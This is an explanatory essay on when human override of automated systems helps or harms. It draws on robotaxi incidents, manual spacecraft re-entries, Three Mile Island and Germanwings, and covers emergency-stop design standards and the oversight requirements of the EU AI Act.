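After the letter, Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars to update their software because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at the scene of an emergency. Its demonstration terms had already prohibited it from operating in heavy smoke. A company can follow such a rule for weather by checking the forecast and calling in its cars, but smoke from a building can appear on one street without warning. The car then has to detect the smoke to follow the rule, and the recall suggests that Zoox's cars could not always do so. Everything that depends on the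 ADS detecting a hazard has the same weakness, including its requests for remote assistance.

Human drivers can miss the signs of a fire too, but a firefighter can shout at them to back up. With an empty Zoox, the firefighter has to get a response from the ADS or an assistant. The demonstration terms required the cars to be movable in automated or manual mode, but gave the job of moving them to Zoox's own staff, who can't clear the road for a waiting fire engine if they are 15 minutes away.

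### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla started a commercial Cybercab service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, without an exemption. The next day NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the company had properly certified about 1,000 of the cars, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026), which credits Reuters. State records that morning showed only 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas.

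*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) describes the 21 requests that NHTSA sent Tesla on September 10, which the company had to answer under oath. NHTSA asked how a car with no pedals could meet the rule that a foot control must work the brakes. It also asked about turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns, a difficulty that Google had raised in 2015, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla had fitted such controls and then removed them, it might have broken a separate ban on disabling required safety equipment.

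Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond and got until October 30. It answered, but the public version contains only a statement that the entire file is confidential business information. It is hard to see why the company's explanation of how it met a published rule about a brake pedal should be a trade secret, though other parts of the file may well contain some.

NHTSA had announced no decision by early November. Zoox's history suggests that the agency might find violations and Tesla might then apply for an exemption. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes an interim rule, issued on July 31, that makes this route easier by allowing an exemption to cover cars built before the agency grants it. NHTSA presents the change as a way to improve access for companies developing these vehicles. Tesla would still be limited to 2,500 cars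 a year until the agency changed the brake standard and the other rules that assume a human driver.

### Passengers who could not stop the car or get away

In December 2024, a Waymo taking Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur, to an airport in Arizona began driving in circles around a parking lot. He recorded his call to the company, in which an employee asked him to open the app and told him she could not control the car herself. Waymo later said the delay lasted just over five minutes and the car then took him to his destination.

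Nobody was hurt, but the call shows that a passenger can have several ways to ask for help and still feel trapped. He could not safely step out of the moving car, and the person he reached could not stop it. The control that might have stopped it was in an app he had to navigate while the car circled. Waymo's car also had a working brake pedal a few feet in front of him, but he was not supposed to touch it.

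A passenger may also need the car to keep moving. In September 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed still because it would not drive at people. A human driver might have reversed, or edged forward until the men moved. A stop button would have been useless to the passenger and getting out could have been dangerous, so she depended on locked doors and outside help.

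These are single incidents that became known because the passengers recorded them. They show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Nobody publishes a count of passengers who asked a robotaxi to stop and did not get a prompt response.

### When many cars need help at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic signals out across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm what their sensors detected before they crossed. Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

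The request for confirmation was a precaution that would have delayed cars by only a few seconds if one signal had been dead. The power cut turned it into a common-cause failure, because many cars needed help at the same time and exhausted the help available. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections with less hesitation.

A lost connection can also leave driverless cars stopped in traffic. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in and around one street in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood and blocked traffic. Cruise said that a large music festival had overloaded the wireless network, which delayed its contact with the cars. More remote assistants would not have helped, because the cars could not connect to the ones on duty.

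A backlog of requests for help can form quickly. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each needs three minutes of help every five hours (300 minutes). The fleet then needs an average of 10 assistants (1,000 × 3/300). A cautious company might employ 20, and on an ordinary day half of them would be idle.

Suppose a power cut leaves 500 cars needing help at once. Together they need 1,500 minutes of help, which takes 20 assistants 75 minutes to provide. The average car waits 36 minutes before an assistant responds. If the other 500 cars continue to need help at the usual rate, they occupy five assistants, and the remaining 15 need 100 minutes to clear the backlog.

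| Response to 500 simultaneous requests | Time to clear them |
|---|---|
| 20 assistants, no other calls | 75 minutes |
| 20 assistants, with ordinary calls from the other 500 cars | 100 minutes |
| 250 assistants, no other calls | 6 minutes |
| 20 assistants, but 90 percent of the cars manage without help | 9 minutes |

These figures are illustrative, and real calls vary in length, but they show why a company can't plan for a citywide emergency from its average workload. Keeping 250 people ready for a rare event would be very expensive. Software that lets most of the cars handle a dead signal on their own gets almost the same result with the original 20 people. But it also brings back the danger that the precaution was meant to prevent, because some cars will cross when they should have requested help.

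A passenger who presses a help button during the power cut may join the same queue as calls from the cars. The company could answer passengers first or keep a few assistants free for them. It would also help if cars could leave an intersection before stopping to wait. Five hundred cars stopped in intersections for 75 minutes could delay ambulances and fire engines as well as their own passengers. If the cars were parked at the curb instead, their passengers would still be delayed but could get out and walk.

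## When human override helps and when it does harm

Human override can help or do harm, depending on who takes over, what they know and how much time they have. Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco were waiting for a person's judgment, but Google had argued that passengers' judgment would make its cars less safe. On two early spaceflights, the crew steered the spacecraft home after its automation failed. At Three Mile Island and on Germanwings Flight 9525, people used working controls in ways that led to disaster.

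### Two re-entries by hand

In May 1963 Gordon Cooper was on the 19th orbit of the last Mercury mission when a signal wrongly indicated that his capsule, Faith 7, had begun re-entry. Two orbits later, a short circuit knocked out the automatic system that kept the capsule pointing the right way. Carbon dioxide was also building up in his spacesuit. According to NASA, Cooper told mission control, "Things are beginning to stack up a little." Spacefacts' *Human Orbital Spaceflights* adds that he had lost all instrument readings of the capsule's orientation.

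To leave orbit, a spacecraft fires its retrorockets against its direction of travel, which slows it enough to fall into the atmosphere. Cooper used the horizon to line up the capsule and a watch to time the firing. He then steadied the capsule by hand while the rockets burned, according to White Eagle Aerospace's *The Last American to Orbit the Earth Alone*. He landed within five miles of the recovery ship, the most accurate landing of the Mercury program.

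Cooper knew that the automatic system had failed, and he knew what it was supposed to do. He had at least one full orbit, about an hour and a half, to prepare. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that another astronaut, John Glenn, coached him from the ground. Mercury had four control modes that pilots could use separately or together, and the short circuit did not disable them all. The window also showed the spacecraft's orientation without electricity, and engineers who reviewed the program's three ways of showing orientation rated the window the most versatile and reliable.

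Pavel Belyayev and Alexei Leonov had to do the same on the Soviet spacecraft Voskhod 2 in March 1965, the day after Leonov made the first spacewalk. In Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nightmare of Voskhod 2*, Leonov recalls checking the instruments five minutes before the braking engine was due to fire and realizing the automatic guidance was not working properly. RussianSpaceWeb traces the fault to the equipment that used the Sun to orient the spacecraft. AmericaSpace's *To Swim in Space* (2014) suggests gas from the charges that jettisoned the airlock probably disabled a sensor.

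Voskhod carried a spare set of retrorockets, according to Drew Ex Machina's *The Mission of Voskhod 2* (2015), but they couldn't help if the spacecraft was pointing the wrong way. Officials on the ground told the crew to switch to manual control, aim the spacecraft themselves and fire the engine on the next orbit, with later orbits in reserve.

The Soviet crew, Belyayev and Leonov, also knew what had failed, but the layout of their cabin apparently forced them to leave their seats to use the optical viewfinder, which delayed the firing by almost a minute. A spacecraft in low orbit covers about 7.7 kilometers a second, so a 50-second delay would move the landing point by nearly 400 kilometers. They came down in a forest far from the planned site, and both survived.

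### The cooling pumps at Three Mile Island

The operators of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, were also trained, but they misunderstood what was happening in the plant. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. In October 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that a control-room light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators thought the light meant that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

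Two minutes into the accident, after the pressure had dropped sharply, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100. The commission concluded that the pumps would have prevented damage to the reactor core, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left them alone.

The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that helps keep the cooling water under enough pressure not to boil at 500 to 600 degrees Fahrenheit. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that they had been trained to treat a high level as a sign of enough water. But as the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed up the level in the pressurizer while the reactor was losing water. The operators feared the whole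 system was about to fill with water, so they slowed the pumps.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. Some of the most useful indicators were on the back of the control panel. The operators therefore had no easy way to find the few readings that contradicted their belief.

They also had not received a warning that other people already had. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising. There were no serious consequences, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and closing a second valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote in an internal memo that at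 full power the core would quite possibly have lost its covering of water. Neither the manufacturer nor the US nuclear regulator told other plants what operators should do.

An Atomic Insights contributor argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the operators' training required them to slow the pumps, and that their real errors came later. The commission's findings largely support the first point, though the commission also held the operators responsible for some improper decisions. Better operators with the same training and instruments might well have slowed the pumps too.

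The operators misused their manual control of the pumps, which could have protected the core without their intervention. But someone still had to close the second valve to stop the leak, so the accident does not show that the operators should have had no controls.

### The locked door on Germanwings 9525

The copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 understood what his controls would do when he deliberately flew the Airbus A320 into the French Alps on March 24, 2015, killing all 150 people on board.

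The co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 was able to crash the aircraft without overriding its automation. According to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French investigators' final report, he waited until the captain had left the cockpit. Less than a minute later, he changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest value it accepts. The autopilot stayed on throughout the ten-minute descent. A ground-proximity system sounded a warning for the last 25 seconds but could not steer the aircraft.

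The control that might have saved the aircraft was on the other side of the cockpit door. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, regulators required cockpit doors strong enough to keep intruders out. If a pilot collapses alone in the cockpit, the crew outside can type an emergency code on a keypad. A buzzer sounds in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. But a conscious pilot can move a switch to LOCK, which cancels the request and disables the keypad for five minutes. The pilot can repeat this indefinitely.

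On the previous flight, also while alone in the cockpit, the copilot had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times. On the next flight, the people who might have stopped him had much less information. French air traffic controllers could see the aircraft descending, but their screens did not show the altitude it was heading for. Civil and military controllers called 14 times and got no answer. The cockpit recorder picked up someone asking for the door to be opened, then violent blows against it.

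The BEA considered designs that would let a pilot re-enter the cockpit against the wishes of the pilot inside, including fingerprint locks and a key that the departing pilot carries. Its investigators wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." The BEA recommended no change to the door because it judged attacks from the cabin to be the greater threat.

European regulators had recommended soon after the crash that two people always be in the cockpit. The BEA thought this could help, since a flight attendant could open the door and might deter a suicidal pilot. But some earlier suicides had occurred with two pilots present, and the rule also lets in another person who could be a threat.

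### The tasks that automation leaves behind

Cooper had recently trained for the job he took over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this becomes less likely as automation improves. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators end up with an arbitrary set of the hardest tasks and little chance to practice them.

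When automation takes over, operators' physical skills fade first. After years of only watching, an experienced operator who once moved the process smoothly to a new level with a few actions may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as a beginner does. It may then be hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the operator's clumsy correction. This loss of skill is especially harmful because operators usually take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual actions.

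Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from automation has no such preparation. Operators can't realistically solve this by watching more closely, because even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to write down the readings doesn't help much either, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

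The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get almost no practice from real failures. Bainbridge also worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned through years of manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Bainbridge used the case to show how much skill matters to people, since operators who keep their skills know they can take over.

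*The ironies of human factors* (2025) treats the variability of human performance as indispensable, because the usual remedies of training, procedures and automation would seldom work without it. Cooper's use of a watch and the horizon fits this view. Three Mile Island fits it too, though with a worse outcome, because the operators were also filling a gap that their procedures had left.

Bainbridge recommended manual takeover only in some cases. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop automatically. If a process can safely wait a few minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, manual shutdown is acceptable. When a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the possible damage is unacceptable, they should not build the process.

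### How well people take over

The loss of skill and awareness that Bainbridge described is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris tested it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995) by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions from stored rules, and then making the program fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. Intermediate levels of automation preserved awareness best. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason for the loss of awareness was that people process information less actively when they only watch.

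The result of a single experiment could depend on the particular task. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided the work into four stages, which were gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over a later one. For each experiment they calculated a correlation, from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and people's results.

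| Outcome as automation increased | Average correlation | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | Better |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 | Worse |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | Worse |
| Workload | −0.24 | Lower, but not clearly different from zero |

The harm was most likely when automation chose actions as well as analyzing information. For example, a medical system that only suggests a diagnosis leaves the doctor to work out a treatment. If it also selects the treatment, the doctor has less reason to think the case through.

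The results behind these averages vary widely. The figure for performance after a failure comes from only nine experiments, several of which found little or no effect. In one of them, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a simulated control task during which the automation failed several times, and the correlation between automation and recovery was close to zero. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that results from simple tasks can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, which they consider different in kind. The meta-analysis is good evidence that the problem exists, but designers can't use it to predict how badly a particular pilot or driver will perform.

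People have less time to take over on the road than in orbit. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 31 meters a second. Suppose a driver needs three seconds to look up and grab the wheel, and another seven to understand the traffic. The car will travel about 94 meters before the driver has any control, and another 219 before the driver knows what to do. A study that measures only how soon the driver touches the wheel will miss the second delay and count a quick but inadequate response, such as the Lion Air 610 captain's first pull on the column, as a success.

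Driving experiments may make takeover look easier than it is. In two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, drivers had to intervene about once every three minutes. Automation made driving less physically demanding and helped people perform a second task. But drivers who expect a problem every three minutes have a good reason to stay alert that they would lack if the system failed once in several years.

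It is also unclear how much attention drivers give the road while partial automation is on. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed. Some found that drivers glanced away from the road much more. Some found a poor level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. All of this concerns licensed drivers in a driver's seat, so a robotaxi passenger who has been reading or sleeping would probably do worse.

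### What the crash rates can settle

If software crashes less often than people do, humans have fewer failures to correct. The latest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers. It compares crash rates over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel to those of human drivers, for 11 types of crash. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries, 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections.

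In a newer study from outside Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, reported in July 2026 that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They compared 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles from 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News.

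Waymo's advantage varied by city. Its crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, though Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that the sample there was small. Crashes that caused injuries were 81 percent less common across the four cities.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives two reasons for caution when comparing Waymo's safety record with that of human drivers. Waymo did not use freeways during the study, while 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Its cars also often drive empty, so fewer people are in them to be injured. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a paper from Waymo by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, points out that human drivers' crash risk is higher at night, especially on weekends, so a fair comparison also has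 to allow for when the cars are on the road.

Even so, an independent group found a large difference with its own method, so Waymo's results are hard to dismiss as company publicity. They are strong evidence that Waymo's software drives more safely than the average person on the streets where it operates, but they provide little information about Zoox's or Tesla's software.

Studies comparing Waymo's software with human drivers can't show whether giving passengers an override would prevent crashes or cause more. That would require comparing the same software with and without an override, but Waymo's passengers may not use the steering wheel or pedals.

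Crash counts also leave out some situations in which a passenger would most want to intervene. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the IIHS study did not cover cars that block emergency vehicles or pass school buses. Johns's trip around the parking lot in Arizona would not have counted either, because the car hit nothing.

### A test for keeping a control

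A simple calculation can help to compare controls. Designers should keep a control if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the harm it is likely to cause:

rate of failures it could fix × chance of correct use × loss averted > rate of needless use × chance of harm × loss caused

Suppose one robotaxi trip in a million has a failure that a passenger could fix, and on one trip in 10,000 a passenger uses the control needlessly. Suppose also that an accident causes the same loss whether the software or the passenger is to blame. The figures in this example are invented.

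| | Steering wheel | Stop request |
|---|---|---|
| Failures it could fix, per trip | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of correct use | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Needless uses, per trip | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that a needless use causes harm | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Accidents prevented per billion trips | 200 | 500 |
| Accidents caused per billion trips | 1,000 | 10 |

On these figures, the steering wheel causes five times as many accidents as it prevents, while the stop request prevents 50 times as many as it causes. The main difference is that a needless request is much less likely to cause harm, because the software still chooses where to stop.

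The conclusion about the stop request would hold even if the estimates were far off. If only one request in 100 worked when a passenger needed it, perhaps because the same fault had disabled the software, the control would still prevent as much harm as it caused. The conclusion about the steering wheel is less certain. If the failures it could fix were usually fatal and the accidents it caused mostly just dented bumpers, the loss averted could easily be more than five times the loss caused, which would justify keeping the wheel.

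By the same test, spacecraft needed manual controls. Mercury flew six crewed missions and Voskhod two, and the automation failed before re-entry on at least two of those eight flights. With failures that frequent and highly trained crews, manual control was worth having even if they sometimes made mistakes with it. By contrast, elevator passengers used stop switches for trivial reasons and could do little with them in a real emergency.

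The formula is harder to apply to the Germanwings crash. Someone who wants to cause harm will choose the moment and method most likely to succeed, so the chance of harm is close to one and the loss may be enormous. Deliberate misuse therefore needs its own estimate, separate from the one for accidental or careless use.

Researchers have measured only some of these inputs. Crash rates give a rough upper limit on how many injury crashes a passenger could prevent. EVwire reports that Waymo estimates its cars had 707 fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles than human drivers would have had, or 82 percent fewer. That implies Waymo's cars had about 155 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles. If the average trip is five miles, that is about 3.5 per million trips.

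Other drivers must have caused some of these, so a passenger could not have prevented them all. Even if a steering wheel could have fixed every one, it would still fail the test with the other figures unchanged, because it needs five fixable failures per million trips to break even. This limit does not include smoke, medical emergencies or cars that trap their passengers without crashing.

The other inputs are mostly guesses. Simulators show how some pilots and drivers respond to failures, but not how often an untrained passenger would use a stop button correctly. Nobody appears to have measured how often a needless stop leads to a crash. Robotaxi companies could estimate how often passengers stop a car needlessly by asking them why they requested the stop.

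## How to design a stop or override that works

The robotaxi calculation assumed that half of the passengers who needed a stop request would use it successfully, but the real share depends on the design. The failures in elevators, cars, aircraft and power stations suggest six requirements for a stop or override. People should be able to find and use it without training. It should work without the system it backs up, take priority over the automation, show that the machine has carried out the command, and lead to a safe state. People should also test and practice it.

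Two engineering standards already cover most of what a working stop or override needs. ISO 13850 (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization, covers emergency stops on industrial machinery. It is voluntary, but European law requires an emergency stop on most machinery, and manufacturers usually comply by following the standard. IEEE 603, from the US-based engineering association IEEE, covers the safety systems of nuclear power stations. US regulations make its 1991 edition binding on newer plants.

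### Finding the control

Someone in an emergency may be looking for the control for the first time, in the dark or in smoke. ISO 13850 therefore requires an emergency stop to be red, with a yellow background where practicable, and to work with a single action. The stop button on a portable control panel does nothing once the panel is unplugged, so the standard also requires manufacturers to prevent people from confusing working buttons with dead ones.

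A control that is easy to find is also easy to misuse. Under the European Union's rolling-stock rules (2025), every passenger door on a train must have an emergency release inside that works below 10 kilometers an hour. Manufacturers may let the release work at any speed, but only if the passenger has to perform at least two actions in succession. The second action takes a moment longer but makes it much less likely that someone will open the door of a fast train by leaning on a handle.

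Everyday use can prepare people for an emergency better than a label can. People who open a car door with a mechanical handle on every trip practice the emergency exit each time. Tesla's planned combined handle would rely on the same habit.

### Working when the main system has failed

A common-cause failure should not be able to disable both the automation and its override. The nuclear safety standard IEEE 603 requires that control-room operators be able to manually start the protective actions that the plant starts automatically, such as shutting down the reactor. These manual controls must take as few actions, and depend on as little equipment, as possible. In 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also called for plants with computerized safety systems to have manual controls and displays that were independent of the safety computers and different in design, so that one software error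 could not disable both.

European trains have a simpler fallback. If the passenger alarm system has failed, or staff have isolated it, using the alarm must apply the brakes directly. The driver then can't choose where to stop, but passengers can still stop the train. A robotaxi stop button that works only through the automated driving system (ADS) has no such fallback.

### Taking priority and keeping it

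When a person and an automatic system control the same machine, they can work against each other, as the copilot and the autopilot did on the approach to Nagoya. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop overrides all other functions in every operating mode. The machine must stay stopped until someone resets the emergency stop by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine.

An automated system should not keep reactivating after a person overrides it. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX could do so until Boeing redesigned it.

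IEEE 603 also requires that a protective action, once started, continue to completion, and that returning the system to normal take a deliberate action. These requirements prevent operators from canceling the protective action by accident or by letting go of a switch too early. They would not have been enough at Three Mile Island, because the operators there slowed the pumps on purpose and the standard allows deliberate interventions.

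### Showing that the machine has obeyed

A sensor on the stuck valve at Three Mile Island would have shown the operators that it was still open. IEEE 603 requires displays to cover both the part of a safety system that gives commands and the part that carries them out.

A train passenger who uses the alarm gets two signals. CEN's *Railway applications* (2014), a European standard for passenger alarms, requires a light beside the handle to flash and a sound to start within one second, to confirm that the alarm has registered. When the driver acknowledges the alarm, the light turns steady and the sound stops, so the passenger can tell that someone has noticed.

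A robotaxi could give the same two signals and add a third that shows where it will stop. Passengers who can see that the car will pull over in 200 meters have less reason to open a door in traffic.

### Ending in a safe state

ISO 13850 allows two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts power to the motors immediately. The other uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power. A heavy spinning part may stop sooner with the second method, because it would coast without power.

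The stop must also not interfere with equipment for releasing trapped people. If a press has closed on a worker's hand, stopping the press leaves the hand trapped. The standard treats an emergency stop as an addition to guards and other protection, not a substitute for them, because the machine can injure someone before anyone reaches the button.

### Testing the control and the people

IEEE 603 requires that engineers can test safety equipment without leaving a nuclear plant unprotected, and that the control room continuously shows when someone has bypassed part of the safety system. Similarly, European trains must give the driver a permanent indication when the passenger alarm is not working. Judging by the missing logs for firefighters' service in elevators, rules alone don't ensure that anyone does the tests.

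Designers can test whether a stranger will find the handle by asking people who have never seen the vehicle to get out of it in the dark. Tests of the hardware cannot show this, and small trials with volunteers can be misleading. If 20 volunteers all succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 14 percent, because at that rate 20 people in a row would succeed about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To bring that upper limit down to 1 percent, about 300 people in a row would have to succeed.

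Operators can also practice, as Cooper did before he steered his Mercury capsule home. Passengers won't have practiced, so their controls have to work for someone who has never thought about them.

### Who gets the last word

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), Charles Billings, a physician and aviation researcher at NASA, made the best-known argument for keeping people in charge of automation. He argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. To command effectively they have to be involved, and to be involved they have to be informed. They also have to be able to monitor the automation, so it must behave predictably. Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilots, because people make mistakes too, and he wanted each to have information about what the other was going to do.

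By these principles, an override is not enough by itself. The first 737 MAX pilots had cutout switches but no information about MCAS, and the MD-88 captain had an altitude-hold button but could not predict what the autopilot would do.

In *Human Centered Automation: Oxymoron or Common Sense?* (1995), Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned whether a person should always have the final say. People are poor at monitoring for long periods and make bad decisions under time pressure, and some events happen too fast for them to respond. The way operators controlled the pumps at Three Mile Island supports his doubts.

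The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. Fitting an override switch is cheaper than following all of Billings's principles, but a manufacturer that fits one without the information and training those principles require may protect itself more than its customers.

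Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, disputed the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. Sheridan and William Verplank had published a scale in 1978 with ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts without regard to the person. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman replaced this scale with two, one for automation and one for human control, so a design could score high on both. For example, a digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings.

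Shneiderman did not recommend this combination for everything. He accepted full computer control of airbags, because they have to inflate before a person could decide to inflate them.

Having two scales does not settle what happens in a conflict. If a pilot pulls the nose up while software pushes it down, only one can prevail. The camera avoids this problem because the photographer and the software mostly decide different things, so Shneiderman's claim is most useful when designers can divide a task the same way. With a robotaxi's stop request, for instance, the passenger decides to end the trip and the ADS decides where to stop.

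### What the EU's AI Act leaves open

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the act classifies as high-risk. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

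The article does not define a safe state, set a response time, require the button to work independently of the system it stops, or specify how to test the button. All the oversight measures apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives companies considerable room for interpretation.

Some high-risk software has no obvious safe state. If a program ranks emergency calls by urgency, stopping it is safe only if staff can immediately rank the calls themselves. Otherwise, a button that halts the program instantly could leave callers worse off. The article also gives the stop function to the people who oversee the system, so a person whose call the program has ranked too low can't use it.

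Overseers must be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, but awareness alone does not prevent overreliance. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes an expert who warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, examined 41 such policies. It concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them, while their presence makes flawed systems look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting a system. Article 14 requires companies to make oversight possible but does not explicitly require them to measure how often overseers catch a mistake.

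None of this is in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the one that ranks emergency calls, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that have their own safety laws. Legislators said they delayed the requirements partly because technical standards were late. Those standards could supply some of the missing detail.

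Systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most vehicles. Cars, trains and aircraft remain under their own safety laws, and regulators only have to take the act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group, but required the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2, 2028.

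The act still covers elevators directly, since the 2026 regulation removed only machinery from the original list, which activeMind.legal's *Annex I* reproduces. But under the regulation, software meant solely to improve efficiency or convenience does not perform a safety function. A program that only assigns riders to elevator cars would probably not count as high-risk, while one that controlled the brakes might.

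### Why a train driver can hold off the brake

Stopping a train can be the wrong response to an emergency. Suppose a fire starts on a train traveling at 100 kilometers an hour through a tunnel, 2 kilometers from the next station. If the train keeps going, it will get there in just over a minute. If it stops, the passengers may have to walk the 2 kilometers through smoke, which would take 33 minutes at one meter a second.

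European rules therefore let passengers raise the alarm but give the driver a chance to choose where to stop. The European Union requires an alarm in every compartment and entrance vestibule, and CEN specifies the timing of the signals. Between stations, the sequence is as follows:

| Time after a passenger uses the alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 1 second | A light flashes and a sound starts beside the passenger |
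| Within 2 seconds | The driver gets a flashing light and a sound |
| Before about 10 seconds | The driver can acknowledge the alarm, which prevents automatic braking |
| At 10 seconds, give or take 1 | If the driver has not acknowledged the alarm, the train starts to brake |
| After that | The driver can override the automatic braking at any time |

The driver has at least seven seconds to respond, even if the signal arrives as late and the brakes apply as early as the standard allows. If the driver has collapsed, nobody acknowledges the alarm and the train stops. A driver who acknowledges it can carry on to the next station, and the rules set no limit on how long that takes. The passenger cannot cancel the alarm or force the train to stop sooner.

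The driver can also talk to the person who raised the alarm, or on some trains to other staff, who can find out what is wrong. The alarm alone does not show whether the emergency is a fire or a heart attack. In either case, a station is usually a better place to stop than a tunnel.

If someone uses the alarm while the train is standing at a platform or pulling away from it, the brakes apply at once, and the driver can release them only after the train has stopped completely. This is because a passenger may have a hand or a coat caught in a door, and a train accelerating from rest at 0.4 meters per second squared would drag that person 20 meters in ten seconds. The platform is also a good place for passengers to get out. Under the 2014 standard, a train with no equipment to detect the platform counts as having left it after about 100 meters or 16 seconds.

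An open door could also keep a train in a dangerous place. Normally a train cannot apply power unless every door is closed and locked, which protects passengers from falling out. But the driver must be able to override this in exceptional situations. Otherwise, a passenger who opened a door during a fire in a tunnel could prevent the train from leaving.

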